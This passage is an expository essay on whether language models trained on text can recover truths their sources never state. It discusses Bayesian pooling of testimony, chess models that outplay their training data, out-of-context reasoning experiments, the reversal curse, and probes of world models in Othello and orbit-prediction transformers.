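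Bayesian inference from testimony treats opinions as data and uses Bayes' rule to compute a posterior from them. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) calls the real or imaginary person who does this a "supra Bayesian". This person needs to know how probable each combination of opinions would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Dietrich and List say it is unclear where anyone would get such a detailed model in practice. A language model might get one from its training data, in which the same kinds of writers discuss many other subjects. On some of those subjects, other texts reveal who was right.

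### One hundred authors

Suppose 100 people wrote about whether the port town's harbour froze over in a certain winter. Each is right 60% of the time, whichever answer is true, and their mistakes are independent. Sixty say yes and forty say no. If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, the average opinion is 0.6. If the writers instead give probabilities that allow for their error rate, 0.6 for those who say yes and 0.4 for those who say no, linear and logarithmic pooling both give about 0.52. A majority vote gives yes but doesn't show how sure to be.

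A Bayesian who knows how reliable the writers are and starts at even odds multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, for each yes and divides them by 1.5 for each no. Forty of the yeses cancel the forty noes, and the remaining twenty give odds of

1.5²⁰ ≈ 3,300 to 1

that the harbour froze. The same sixty yeses that produce a lukewarm average amount to near certainty, because a 60-to-40 split in favour of the wrong answer would be very unlikely among so many independent writers.

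This conclusion depends on how reliable the writers are. If they are right only 55% of the time, the odds fall to about 55 to 1. If the question misleads people, so that they are right only 40% of the time, the same answers favour *no* by 3,300 to 1. Someone who thought reliabilities of 40% and 60% equally likely would learn nothing from the vote about which answer is right.

Training doesn't directly reward a model for reaching the Bayesian answer here. If the next document contains a 101st writer's opinion, a predictor that puts the probability of a freeze near 1 should still give "yes" a probability of only 0.6, because such writers are right 60% of the time. A predictor that only counts the earlier answers gives the same forecast. As with the length of the passage to Lisbon, working out the truth improves predictions only if other texts depend on it, such as a ledger of the ships that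 arrived that winter.

Texts provide much less evidence when their authors copy each other. Suppose the 100 texts come from only ten independent writers, each the source of ten texts, and six of the writers say yes and four say no. The odds in favour of yes are then 1.5², or 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69%. A Bayesian who mistook the copies for independent testimony would still calculate odds of 3,300 to 1. Copying can also reverse the answer. If the sixty yeses come from ten original writers and the forty noes from twenty, the evidence favours no by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, even though the average and the majority vote are unchanged.

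Dietrich and List point out that one can't multiply the strengths of two pieces of evidence when they are correlated. To get the right odds, a learner has to work out who copied whom, and text often contains clues, such as identical phrases or a shared spelling mistake. Log loss rewards using those clues, since a predictor that recognises a copied passage can forecast the rest of it almost perfectly. But a predictor could recognise a copy and forecast its words without discounting it as evidence about the harbour.

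### Two hundred diaries

Averaging more opinions doesn't correct an error that everyone shares. Suppose 200 people, each from a different household, keep diaries during a cholera outbreak. Half the households draw water from one pump and half from another, but every diarist blames bad air and none compares the pumps. Thirty of the 100 diaries from households using the first pump mention cholera in the household, compared with 5 of the 100 from households using the second.

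Every pooling method gives bad air as the cause, because all 200 diarists blame it. A supra-Bayesian who learned only their opinions would do no better. If she treated the opinions as independent, she would become extremely confident in bad air. If she knew that the diarists had all learned the theory from the same physicians, she would count them as little more than one opinion, and might conclude that people would have blamed the air whatever the cause was. The opinions would then be no evidence at all, but discarding them would give her no reason to suspect the pumps.

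The reports of illness do. Under a one-rate hypothesis, every household has the same probability of cholera. The best-fitting rate is 35 out of 200, or 17.5%, and at that rate the log loss on which households had cholera is

−35 log₂ 0.175 − 165 log₂ 0.825 ≈ 133.8 bits

A two-rate hypothesis gives the first pump 30% and the second 5%:

−30 log₂ 0.30 − 70 log₂ 0.70 − 5 log₂ 0.05 − 95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 116.8 bits

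The second hypothesis therefore saves about 17 bits (11.8 nats). But it has one more adjustable number, which always allows a fit at least as good. A learner should therefore adopt the second rate only if describing it takes fewer than 17 bits.

Using two rates describes the diaries in 17 fewer bits than using one. If the learner begins by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely and averages over them, the advantage shrinks to 13.6 bits, which still favours two rates by about 12,500 to 1. The learner also has to single out the pump from everything else the diaries record about a household. If there are 1,000 equally plausible ways to divide the households, specifying this one takes another 10 bits and leaves odds of about 12 to 1. With a million ways, it takes 20 bits, which is more than the two rates save. Ten times as many diaries with the same rates would raise the 17-bit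 saving to 170 bits, enough to outweigh those 20 bits.

The diaries strongly support a difference between the pumps, though none of the diarists states it. They don't show that the water causes cholera, since the first pump might stand in a low, foul-smelling street. To rule out the street as the cause, a learner would need to know what happened to people who lived there but drank from the second pump.

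The kind of data makes the discovery possible, since applying Bayes' rule to the opinions alone would not produce it. A model that averaged all the opinions perfectly would still lose 17 bits on the reports of illness compared with one that used the information about the pumps. As with the headaches and the lead pipes, training therefore favours using the pattern, whatever cause the diarists name.

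### Chess models that beat their teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model trained only to imitate people can achieve a higher average score than the best of the experts who produced its training data. They called this *transcendence*.

The researchers trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the text of chess games one character at a time. The training data came from about a billion games played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. The text included only the moves and the result, not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. One model was trained on games by players rated no higher than 1000, and others had caps of 1300 and 1500. To rate the models, the researchers had each play 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish. They had estimated the rating of each level by having Stockfish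 play bots trained to imitate human players. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

How well the models played depended on the *temperature*, a setting applied after training. At a temperature of 1, the program picks each move with the probability the model assigns it. Lower temperatures favour the more probable moves, and near zero the program almost always picks the most probable one. At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500, although Zhang and colleagues elsewhere give the first model's rating as about 1450. The model capped at 1500 did not surpass its cap.

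The theory behind the experiment explains why temperature matters. If every position is equally likely to come from any of the experts, the forecast with the lowest log loss is the plain average of their move probabilities, known as linear pooling. A program that picks moves in proportion to this average, which means sampling at temperature 1, has the same expected score as the average expert, so it can't beat the best one.

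At a low temperature, the same average works as a vote. For example, two players might face a position with one good move and two bad ones. Each plays the good move 40% of the time, but the first otherwise makes one of the mistakes and the second makes the other. Their average gives the good move 40% and each mistake 30%. Picking moves in proportion to these probabilities is right only 40% of the time, but always picking the most probable move is right every time, because the players make different mistakes.

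Zhang and colleagues then looked for the source of the improvement in 100 games that the model capped at 1000 played against Stockfish's lowest level. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points, from 37.8% to just under 40%, and by over 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. The benefit came mainly from a few positions, which fits the idea that a vote removes individual blunders.

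They propose that the model capped at 1500 failed because its training data were too uniform. A player rated 1000 may resemble a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but a player rated 1500 may not resemble an error-prone player rated 2000. In positions common enough to measure, moves did vary less in the data with higher caps. But the comparison covers only three sets of games and leaves out most middlegame positions, because nearly all of those occur only once. Both successful models also ended up near 1500, as would happen if a network of this size and training couldn't play much better. Training a larger network on the same games would help to distinguish the two explanations.

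Lower temperatures also improved several pretrained language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia articles, so the effect isn't limited to chess. Zhang and colleagues say this isn't evidence that a model can produce solutions no human expert could devise, because the gain comes from removing errors. In the harbour example, a low temperature would turn a 60% preference for yes into a yes every time, and in the diaries example it would make the model always name bad air.

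### The model of a judge

The theory in *Transcendence* also covers a single expert who knows the right answer but sometimes responds at random. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) found something similar in people. Goldberg reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists, who had each used 11 scores from a personality questionnaire to rate 861 psychiatric patients as more or less likely to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, he fitted a linear formula that predicted the psychologist's own ratings from the scores, without using the patients' actual diagnoses.

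Even so, 86% of the formulas agreed with the diagnoses better than the psychologists they imitated. The formulas' average correlation with the diagnoses was slightly higher, at 0.31 compared with 0.28 for the psychologists. When Goldberg fitted each formula on only a tenth of the cases and tested it on the remaining patients, it still beat the psychologist in 72% of comparisons. He thought the formulas did better because people are inconsistent. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same scores differently on different days, whereas a formula applies the psychologist's usual strategy every time.

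Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, and the averaged ratings did better than the typical formula, with a correlation of 0.35. Fitting a formula to the averaged ratings lowered the correlation slightly, to 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the random error that a formula could remove. A formula fitted to the actual diagnoses reached 0.46, so the scores held information that the averaged ratings did not capture.

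Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, calls formulas derived from a judge "improper" because their weights aren't chosen to best predict the outcome. He had earlier suggested that these formulas may outperform human judges simply because any linear formula tends to do so if its weights have the right signs. If so, imitating the judge contributes less than Goldberg's explanation implies.

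A formula fitted to a judge's decisions can't correct a belief that the judge holds consistently. Goldberg quotes a warning by Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share a misconception about what some information is worth, a model of them will reproduce it. For example, a formula fitted to the judgments of a physician who believed bad air caused cholera would reproduce that error more consistently than the physician did.

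### Denoising, selection and generalization

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the ways an imitator can outperform its sources into three kinds. *Skill denoising* removes errors that differ from one expert to another, as in the chess experiment. *Skill selection* relies on whichever experts know the subject at hand. *Skill generalization* combines what different experts know to answer a question that none of them could answer.

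To test all three, the researchers built an artificial world of about 25,000 entities, such as people and places, linked by 54,500 facts. They invented the names, so a model couldn't have already learned the facts. Each simulated expert had its own version of this world, with some facts wrong, and wrote paragraphs about the entities in it. The researchers trained language models on these paragraphs and then asked the models to complete facts from the true version.

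For denoising, every expert knew the same share of the facts, and their errors were independent. When 100 experts each knew 20% of the facts, a model that always gave its most probable answer was right more than 80% of the time. Only about 20 of the 100 experts might give the correct answer to a question, but it could still be the most common answer because the other 80 experts spread theirs over many different errors. At a temperature of 1, the model was only about as accurate as a single expert, as the theory predicts.

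Denoising fails when people share a misconception. Selection can still succeed if those who know the truth write about the subject more often than those who don't. Abreu and colleagues show that for two experts, transcendence of this kind requires that, on average, the expert who is better on a question is also more likely to have written about it. In their experiment, they divided the facts into 5,000 areas of expertise and varied how closely the experts kept to what they knew. With enough experts, the model was almost perfectly accurate even when each expert knew just 1% of the facts, and it did better the more closely the experts kept to their areas.

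Selection is still a form of pooling, with weights that depend on the subject. Dietrich and List point out that if an expert's weight in an ordinary linear pool changes from one event to the next, the pooled probabilities may no longer add up correctly. A language model avoids this problem within a single context, because the text so far determines the weight of each kind of writer, and the same weights apply to every possible next token.

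Generalization can't come from pooling opinions, however they are weighted. For example, one expert might know who wrote a film, and another might know which award that writer won. If neither knows both facts, neither can say which award the film's writer won, so there is no correct opinion to select or average.

For this test, Abreu and colleagues trained a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters on 6 million paragraphs of single facts. They also included up to 80,000 sentences that joined two facts known to the same expert, as examples of how to answer questions that combine facts. The test questions joined facts known only to different experts. The model got 34% of them right, compared with 20% for a baseline that used simple shortcuts, such as naming the suitable entity that most often appears with the second relation. The model had learned nearly all the single facts, so the difficulty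 was in joining them.

Rewording the paragraphs in several ways raised the score slightly, to 37%. When the model could first write down the linking entity (the writer in this example), it got over 60% right. Abreu and colleagues observe that this turns the problem back into selection, because each step then requires a fact that some expert has stated. The gain from written reasoning is useful in practice, but it is weaker evidence that training on text led the model to join the facts in its weights.

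They also give a reason to expect joining, based on a preference for simple solutions. A learner that memorises joined facts must store each one, while a learner that joins facts when needed must store each single fact plus a joining method of fixed size. Joining is therefore simpler once the training data contain enough joined examples. The experiment had 80,000 joined examples and 54,500 single facts, so joining was already simpler by this count, unless the method is large. The model still failed on about two-thirds of the questions. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of joined examples, but training evidently does not always find the simpler solution.

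So only generalization goes beyond pooling, and the experiment tests a fairly modest kind. Each answer follows from two facts that experts had stated outright, so it is a case of grade 1 absence. Abreu and colleagues say that their framework doesn't capture "skill discovery". The difference between the pumps is harder to find because no pair of diaries entails it. A learner has to notice that the pump is worth comparing and then gather weak evidence from all 200 diaries.

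## Whether models join evidence scattered across documents

No single cholera diary shows that one pump is worse than the other, and a language model may be trained on each diary separately. To find the difference, it has to accumulate evidence across the diaries in its weights. Researchers study a general version of this ability, *out-of-context reasoning*, in which a model reaches a conclusion from facts that appeared in its training data but not in the prompt. Most of their experiments use fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. The experimenters write that dataset, so they know what evidence it contains and which conclusion it leaves out.

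### Five hidden values

The city, coin and function experiments in *Connecting the Dots* share a design with two other tasks. The researchers choose a hidden value, z, and generate training documents that depend on z without stating it. After fine-tuning a model on these documents, they ask it questions that also depend on z but take a different form. Apart from some practice at combining functions, the training data contain no examples of these questions, so the model can't answer them just by continuing the kind of documents it was trained on.

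| Task | Hidden value z | What one document gives | A test question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | The city behind a label such as "City 50337" | Its distance or direction from a known city | Which city is it? |
| Coins | How often a named coin lands heads | The result of one flip | Is the coin more likely to land heads? |
| Functions | The rule behind a name made of random letters | The rule's output for one number | What is the rule? |
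| Mixture of functions | Two rules without names | Three numbers and their outputs under one of the rules | Which rules could have produced these? |
| Parity | Eight variables, each 0 or 1 | Whether a sum of four to six of them is odd or even | What is the value of this variable? |

For the city task, the researchers fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5. Each had to learn five hidden cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) from 25,225 training examples, about 5,000 per city. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, because a few nearby towns would have made the task trivial. To prevent a model from matching the distances to memorised ones, the researchers added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance, converted about half to miles and rounded the results to the nearest hundred.

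When the models predicted distances to other faraway cities, their median errors averaged 283 km. They did worse on cities within 2,000 km, probably because they had trouble producing distances shorter than any in the training data. They named the hidden city correctly 56% of the time. In a multiple-choice question about local food, they gave the right dish a probability of 57%, although the four wrong dishes came from neighbouring countries. That question takes two steps, from the label to the country and from the country to its food.

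A model might often answer "Paris" when asked about an unknown city, simply because Paris is famous. To check for this, the researchers measured how often a model gave each correct answer when they asked about the labels in general. A model that always named one of the five cities would average 20% on this shuffled-prompt baseline, so a score of 56% means that the model had associated particular labels with particular cities. For multiple-choice questions, the baseline was GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning, which mostly refused to answer open questions about the labels.

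Fame caused a different problem when the hidden city was Ankara. The fine-tuned models mistook it for Istanbul, even when the documents included distances to nearby Turkish cities. The two cities are about 350 km apart, while random error and rounding in the main experiment could shift a distance by at most about 280 km. With errors of that size, a Bayesian learner would soon have ruled out Istanbul. The researchers chose famous cities for the main experiment to avoid this bias, so the 56% probably overstates how well the method would work for an obscure place.

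### Weak evidence and failed functions

The coin task is a better test of whether models can add up weak evidence. Judging with 90% accuracy whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time takes at least 122 flips. Training made four passes through 1,500 documents for each coin. Models trained on the 80% coin gave "80%" a higher probability than models trained on the 70% coin did. This difference was enough to sort 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models correctly.

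But every model favoured "80%" over "70%", including those whose coin landed heads 70% of the time. Their forecasts of individual flips were also too extreme, averaging about 0.97 for the 80% coin. Always forecasting 0.97 for that coin would give a log loss of 1.05 bits per flip, worse than the 1 bit from always forecasting 0.5. Fine-tuning on log loss should have corrected this, and the researchers don't know why it didn't. They suspect the models' earlier post-training or some undisclosed feature of OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

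In the function task, the models could write a correct definition for most of the simple rules, and in a separate run they could even define x + 883. They struggled with rules that both multiply and add, such as 3x + 2. They failed completely on x + 5, often giving x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead, but defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time. The researchers could not firmly explain the difference. The models had even more trouble combining two learned functions. They beat the baseline by only 6% when applying one function to the output of another, and by 20% when adding or subtracting two outputs.

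The labels may have helped the models by giving them something to attach each hidden value to. In the mixture task, which had no labels, the models did poorly at picking out the two rules, though still better than the baseline. In the parity task, GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80%. Eight well-chosen documents are enough in principle to work out all eight variables, and the models had 32,000. The researchers didn't test how few documents the models needed, so the gap doesn't measure how inefficient the models are.

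### Why the same evidence did worse in a prompt

The researchers also put up to 200 of the training documents into the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model that had not been fine-tuned. It did worse than the fine-tuned model on every task, and no better than the baseline on cities, coins and parity. Going from 10 documents to 200 made little or no difference. Two hundred distances are enough to locate a city, so in that task the model had the evidence it needed but no way to do the calculation. It had to answer without reasoning in writing, whereas fine-tuning had spread the calculation over many small changes to the weights.

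Given this result, the fine-tuned models probably inferred the city during training, rather than memorising the documents and working it out only when asked. The result doesn't show that training is always better than a prompt, because the researchers chose tasks to demonstrate out-of-context reasoning and didn't try to improve the prompts. GPT-4o did better with the documents in its prompt, though still not as well as a fine-tuned model.

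GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers ran on both, and its typical error on distances was about 180 km, compared with 280 km for GPT-3.5. Since OpenAI hasn't disclosed how the two models differ, the improvement may not come from size. When the researchers repeated the parity task with Llama 3, the 8-billion-parameter version stated the variables' values better than the 70-billion-parameter one.

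### What the models already knew

The hidden values were all of a familiar kind. For Paris and the other cities, GPT-3.5 only had to attach a new label to a place it could already represent. For the functions, it could already add and multiply. The parity variables had no earlier meaning, but there are only 256 ways to assign 0 or 1 to eight of them. A cause of disease that nobody has thought of may be harder to infer.

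The data were also unusually helpful because every document bore on one of the hidden values. Relevant documents would make up a tiny fraction of ordinary training data. The researchers acknowledge that this scarcity could make the task harder, but note that more varied data might also help.

Related experiments suggest that a label isn't always necessary. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to choose risky options, and the models could then describe themselves as risky. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reports that Betley and colleagues also found that training a model to give bird names from the 19th century made it behave in general as if it were living then. Here too, the models had read about risk-taking and the 19th century many times.

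### When a statement contradicts a pattern

Sometimes a model needs a general statement from one kind of document to predict text in another kind. For example, weather reports from 2023 don't show what London will be like in 2050, so a model predicting a 2050 report would also need to use statements in scientific papers that the climate is warming. *Tell, don't show* (Meinke and Evans, 2023) tested whether such statements change a model's predictions when they conflict with the pattern in its examples.

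Meinke and Evans fine-tuned Llama-2 7B Chat on conversations in which an assistant refused to give advice about injured body parts but did give advice about broken objects. They also included statements that the assistant should answer questions about certain body parts that never came up in the conversations. These statements raised the natural log-odds of answering by 0.58 (95% confidence interval ±0.36). Meinke and Evans compare this to a rise from 1% to 3%, but an increase of 0.58 multiplies the odds by about 1.8, which takes 1% to just under 2%.

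A task about teachers tested models of different sizes. In the example profiles, most teachers in European countries were men and most in African countries were women, or the reverse. Separate statements contradicted this pattern for a country absent from the profiles. These statements shifted the log-odds of a teacher's gender by 0.31 nats in the smallest GPT-3 model and by 0.52 in the largest, which has over 400 times as many parameters. The shift was larger in two Llama-2 models, at 1.46 and 0.99. The effect shrank but mostly remained when the statements mentioned only a country's cities and the test named the country, so the models weren't just matching words.

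A Bayesian learner should trust such statements more after seeing similar ones come true. Meinke and Evans added true statements about the examples to provide this evidence. The effect usually grew a little in the teacher task, but in the advice task it fell from 0.58 to 0.42 nats, a difference well within the margin of error. The statements did influence the models, but much less than one would expect if the models weighed how reliable the statements were.

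### The reversal curse

Some failures involve a single fact. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The largest model produced the right name 96.7% of the time when given the description, as in training, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when given the name. For facts that put the name first, it scored 50.0% in the trained direction and 0.0% in reverse. In that reverse test, the correct name was no more probable than a random one, so the model had not partly learned the answer and then failed to state it.

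The same models can easily reverse a fact that is in the prompt. The weakness comes from how training stores facts. Next-token prediction trains a model to produce the composer's name after his work if the text puts them in that order, but doesn't directly train the reverse. In support of this explanation, *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%.

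Real facts often appear in both orders, which helps, but rare ones may appear in only one. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but it could name the celebrity from the parent in only 33% of those cases. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because many facts are rare. Adding reversed copies of the text to the training data reduces the problem.

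The models could nevertheless work out a function's input from its output. *Connecting the Dots* suggests they could do this because the functions were simple and the models already knew how to invert them. Such knowledge would not help a model reverse an arbitrary link between a name and a description.

### From behaviour to its explanation

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested whether models can reason from an observation back to a rule they saw only in training, as a doctor might suspect lead pipes from a patient's headaches. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three invented chatbots. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross gives wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data contained no examples of the chatbots talking.

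The researchers then showed each model a conversation in one chatbot's style and asked for its name. After one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time. But it used that name 49% of the time before seeing any replies, so the German explains only part of the score. It didn't reliably identify the other two chatbots, and GPT-4o mini identified none of them.

In a second experiment, GPT-4o was trained in seven rounds on replies with a rising share of words beginning with vowels. A model already trained on the description of Axolotl reached 50% such words after four rounds, while one without that training took all seven. Earlier training on a written rule can therefore help a model learn faster from later examples of it. This is encouraging but limited evidence for discovery, since somebody had already written the rule down.

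### Two steps without written reasoning

A language model that has stored two facts, such as who wrote a film and which award that writer won, often fails to join them. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on small transformers trained from scratch on artificial facts. The training data included every fact on its own, but only some also appeared in two-step examples.

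In terms of the film example, a model learned to answer new questions if its training had included the fact about the award in other two-step examples. If that fact had appeared in training only by itself, accuracy stayed near chance however long training went on. The lower layers of the network correctly identified the writer, and the upper layers then had to look up the award. But training on single facts had stored the award only in the lower layers, which the calculation had already passed through, and had taught the upper layers only to pass on the result.

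Running the same layers twice largely solved this problem, because the second pass could use facts stored in the lower layers. But *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) shows that the training objective matters too. Two of its three new looped designs answered such questions almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answers. When a looped design was trained to predict every token, as language models are, its accuracy rose and then fell, even though it could still recall both facts. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports more promising results for learning several steps without writing them out, but finds that this takes a lot of training data.

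These results come from small models and artificial facts, whereas a large language model sees most common facts in many combinations. The difficulty should be greatest for obscure facts that nobody has used together with others, and these are also the facts most likely to have unnoticed connections.

### From fine-tuning to ordinary training

*Latent Taxonomies* (2026) came closer to ordinary training by adding new facts about categories as models continued pretraining (next-token training on general text). It measured how strongly the models extended properties within those categories. Models with more prior pretraining usually did this better. Among models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, larger ones did it less well than smaller ones given the same new data. This may be because a larger model can more easily memorise each fact separately, so training puts less pressure on it to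 find what the facts have in common.

A model can also make false connections. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) concludes from experiments on five language models that the same mechanism can produce both correct and false inferences. The models learned to associate concepts that occurred together, whether or not one caused the other. In the port town, such a model might link the headaches to the crowded streets as readily as to the lead pipes.

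The cholera diaries resemble the coin task, with the pump's name in place of the coin's and each household's illness in place of the result of a flip. Rates of 30% and 5% are much easier to tell apart than 70% and 80%, so a capable model could plausibly learn the difference if the diarists regularly named the pump before mentioning illness. If they named it afterwards, training would mostly teach the model to predict the pump from the illness, and the reversal curse suggests that it might not be able to predict illness from the pump.

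The lead pipes would be harder to find. The model would have to link the diaries to the builder's accounts by street, since the two never mention each other. It could reduce its loss without making that link, by learning a separate rate of headaches for each street. That would improve its predictions for the streets it had read about, but not for a new street with lead pipes.

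## Whether accurate prediction recovers the true law behind the data

A separate headache rate for every street can predict the port town's existing diaries as well as a single rule about lead pipes can, but only the rule also predicts headaches on new streets. Philosophers of science say that data *underdetermine* an explanation when a rival explanation fits them equally well.

To find out which kind of explanation a network learns, researchers have trained networks on data from small worlds whose rules they already know.

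### A board that no game record describes

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer on records of the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black or white discs on a grid of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. The transformer received each move as one of 60 tokens. Its data did not describe the rules, the board or which squares were next to each other.

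After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the transformer's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this. When the researchers removed every training game that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible, the error rate on unseen games was still 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read from the transformer's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The best nonlinear probes were wrong about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 25% for similar probes on an untrained transformer. Linear probes had error rates above 20% even on the trained transformer. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later found that the transformer does represent the board linearly. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, point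 out that probe results depend on whether one describes the discs by colour or relative to whose turn it is. A probe can therefore miss information that the transformer encodes in a different form from the one researchers tested.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Li and colleagues therefore altered the internal activity until the probe classified one disc as a different colour. The network's predictions shifted towards moves that would be legal on the altered board, which is good evidence that the representation affects the predictions.

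### Places and dates in language models

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for similar structure in the Llama-2 models. They gave the models the names of about 40,000 places around the world and fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. For the largest model, the probes explained 91% of the variation in position. They explained 84% of the variation in when historical figures died, but only 36% of the variation in position for locations within New York City, many of them obscure.

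Some of this geography might have come from the probe rather than the model. If a model represented only which country a place is in, a probe could learn where each country lies and put every place at its country's centre. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when fitting the probes. On a scale where random guessing scores 0.5, the average error for the largest model rose from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others, but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents the geometry itself.

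They also found individual neurons that responded to place or date. Changing the activity of one such neuron in the smallest model changed the decade the model predicted for a famous song, film and book. But many texts state where places are and when people died, so this is weaker evidence of discovery than the Othello board. Researchers must also choose in advance what to probe for, which makes probes better at confirming a known structure than at finding an unknown one.

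### Orbits without a law of gravitation

Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them with a law of gravitation that also applies to falling objects and tides. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits would learn Newton's law.

They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions every week or every six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, gave each interval its own token, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. It predicted new solar systems extremely well, with a squared error one step ahead about 6,000 times smaller than if it had guessed that the planet would stay where it was.

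Under Newton's law, the force between a star and a planet is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. A model that already used this law should learn to predict forces from a few examples. The researchers fine-tuned the transformer on the true forces at 1% of the points in our solar system, but its predictions for the other points were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions for five random samples.

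| Sample | Formula fitted to the predicted force |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1 / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

These formulas all differ, and three of them don't include the distance. The sines and cosines may not reflect anything the network computes, because this kind of search returns a formula however irregular the predictions are. More importantly, the predictions didn't follow one law. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities did recover Newton's law in all five samples.

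That comparison somewhat favours the simple method. A planet's path barely depends on its own mass, because a heavier planet feels a stronger pull but also resists it more, so the transformer could barely infer m₂ from the orbits. But the missing mass doesn't explain the whole failure. The fine-tuning data included two true forces from each test system to help with this, and in the test on our own solar system, the forces were also scaled so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the masses from the problem. The predictions were still poor. In another run, with pairs of bodies of similar mass, the fitted formula was still wrong (m₁/e^r).

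The researchers also gave a smaller test to three general language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the true size of the force at ten of them, without identifying the numbers as forces. Someone who guessed that the numbers followed an inverse-square law could use just one of them and the distances to calculate the rest. Most of the models' predictions were poor. The formulas fitted to them were simpler than those fitted to the transformer's predictions, but still did not match Newton's law. That law was certainly in the models' training data, so they failed either to recognise that it applied or to use it correctly. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models may do better.

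Experiments with Othello help to explain what such networks learn instead. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to report the whole board, some got the colours of discs wrong but still got the set of legal moves right. They had recovered "enough of" the board to predict the next move, which was all that their original training had rewarded. This partial knowledge still helped with another task. A transformer trained to predict moves and then fine-tuned to judge which colour had more discs was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one fine-tuned without the earlier training.

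### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the orbit result to the model's design. When each interval of distance is a separate token, the network has to learn which intervals are close together. In the transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained, a linear probe on the tokens' representations recovered only 86% of the variation in position. Small distances were badly scrambled, and a network can't calculate a force that depends on distance without representing distance accurately.

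Liu and colleagues therefore gave their transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. The networks' internal representations then depended on how many earlier positions they could use. With 100 positions, linear probes explained 99.8% of the variation in the ellipse's size and shape, but only about 90% of the variation in the force. With two positions, the probes explained 99.9% of the variation in the force and about 90% for the ellipse.

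The network with the longer record made better forecasts, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. In this experiment, lower prediction error therefore went with Kepler's description rather than Newton's. Both descriptions are true of a single planet orbiting a fixed star, and they predict the same path. They differ when planets pull noticeably on each other, but Vafa and colleagues left those pulls out of their simulations, so the orbits contained no evidence for Newton's law over Kepler's ellipses.

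The successful network also had considerable help. Limiting it to two positions built in part of Newton's theory, that a planet's present position and velocity are enough to determine where it goes next. Every simulated star pulled with the same strength. If the stars had differed, two positions would have given the planet's velocity but not the strength of the pull, so the network would have needed at least a third position. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their network represents the force but does not produce an explicit law, and that they could find the force with probes only because they knew what to look for.

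### A street map with impossible streets

Vafa, Chen and colleagues had shown earlier, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), how a model can predict well without a consistent picture of its world. They trained transformers on routes between points in Manhattan, written as lists of compass directions. One model learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after small random changes to street lengths, and a third from random walks through the streets.

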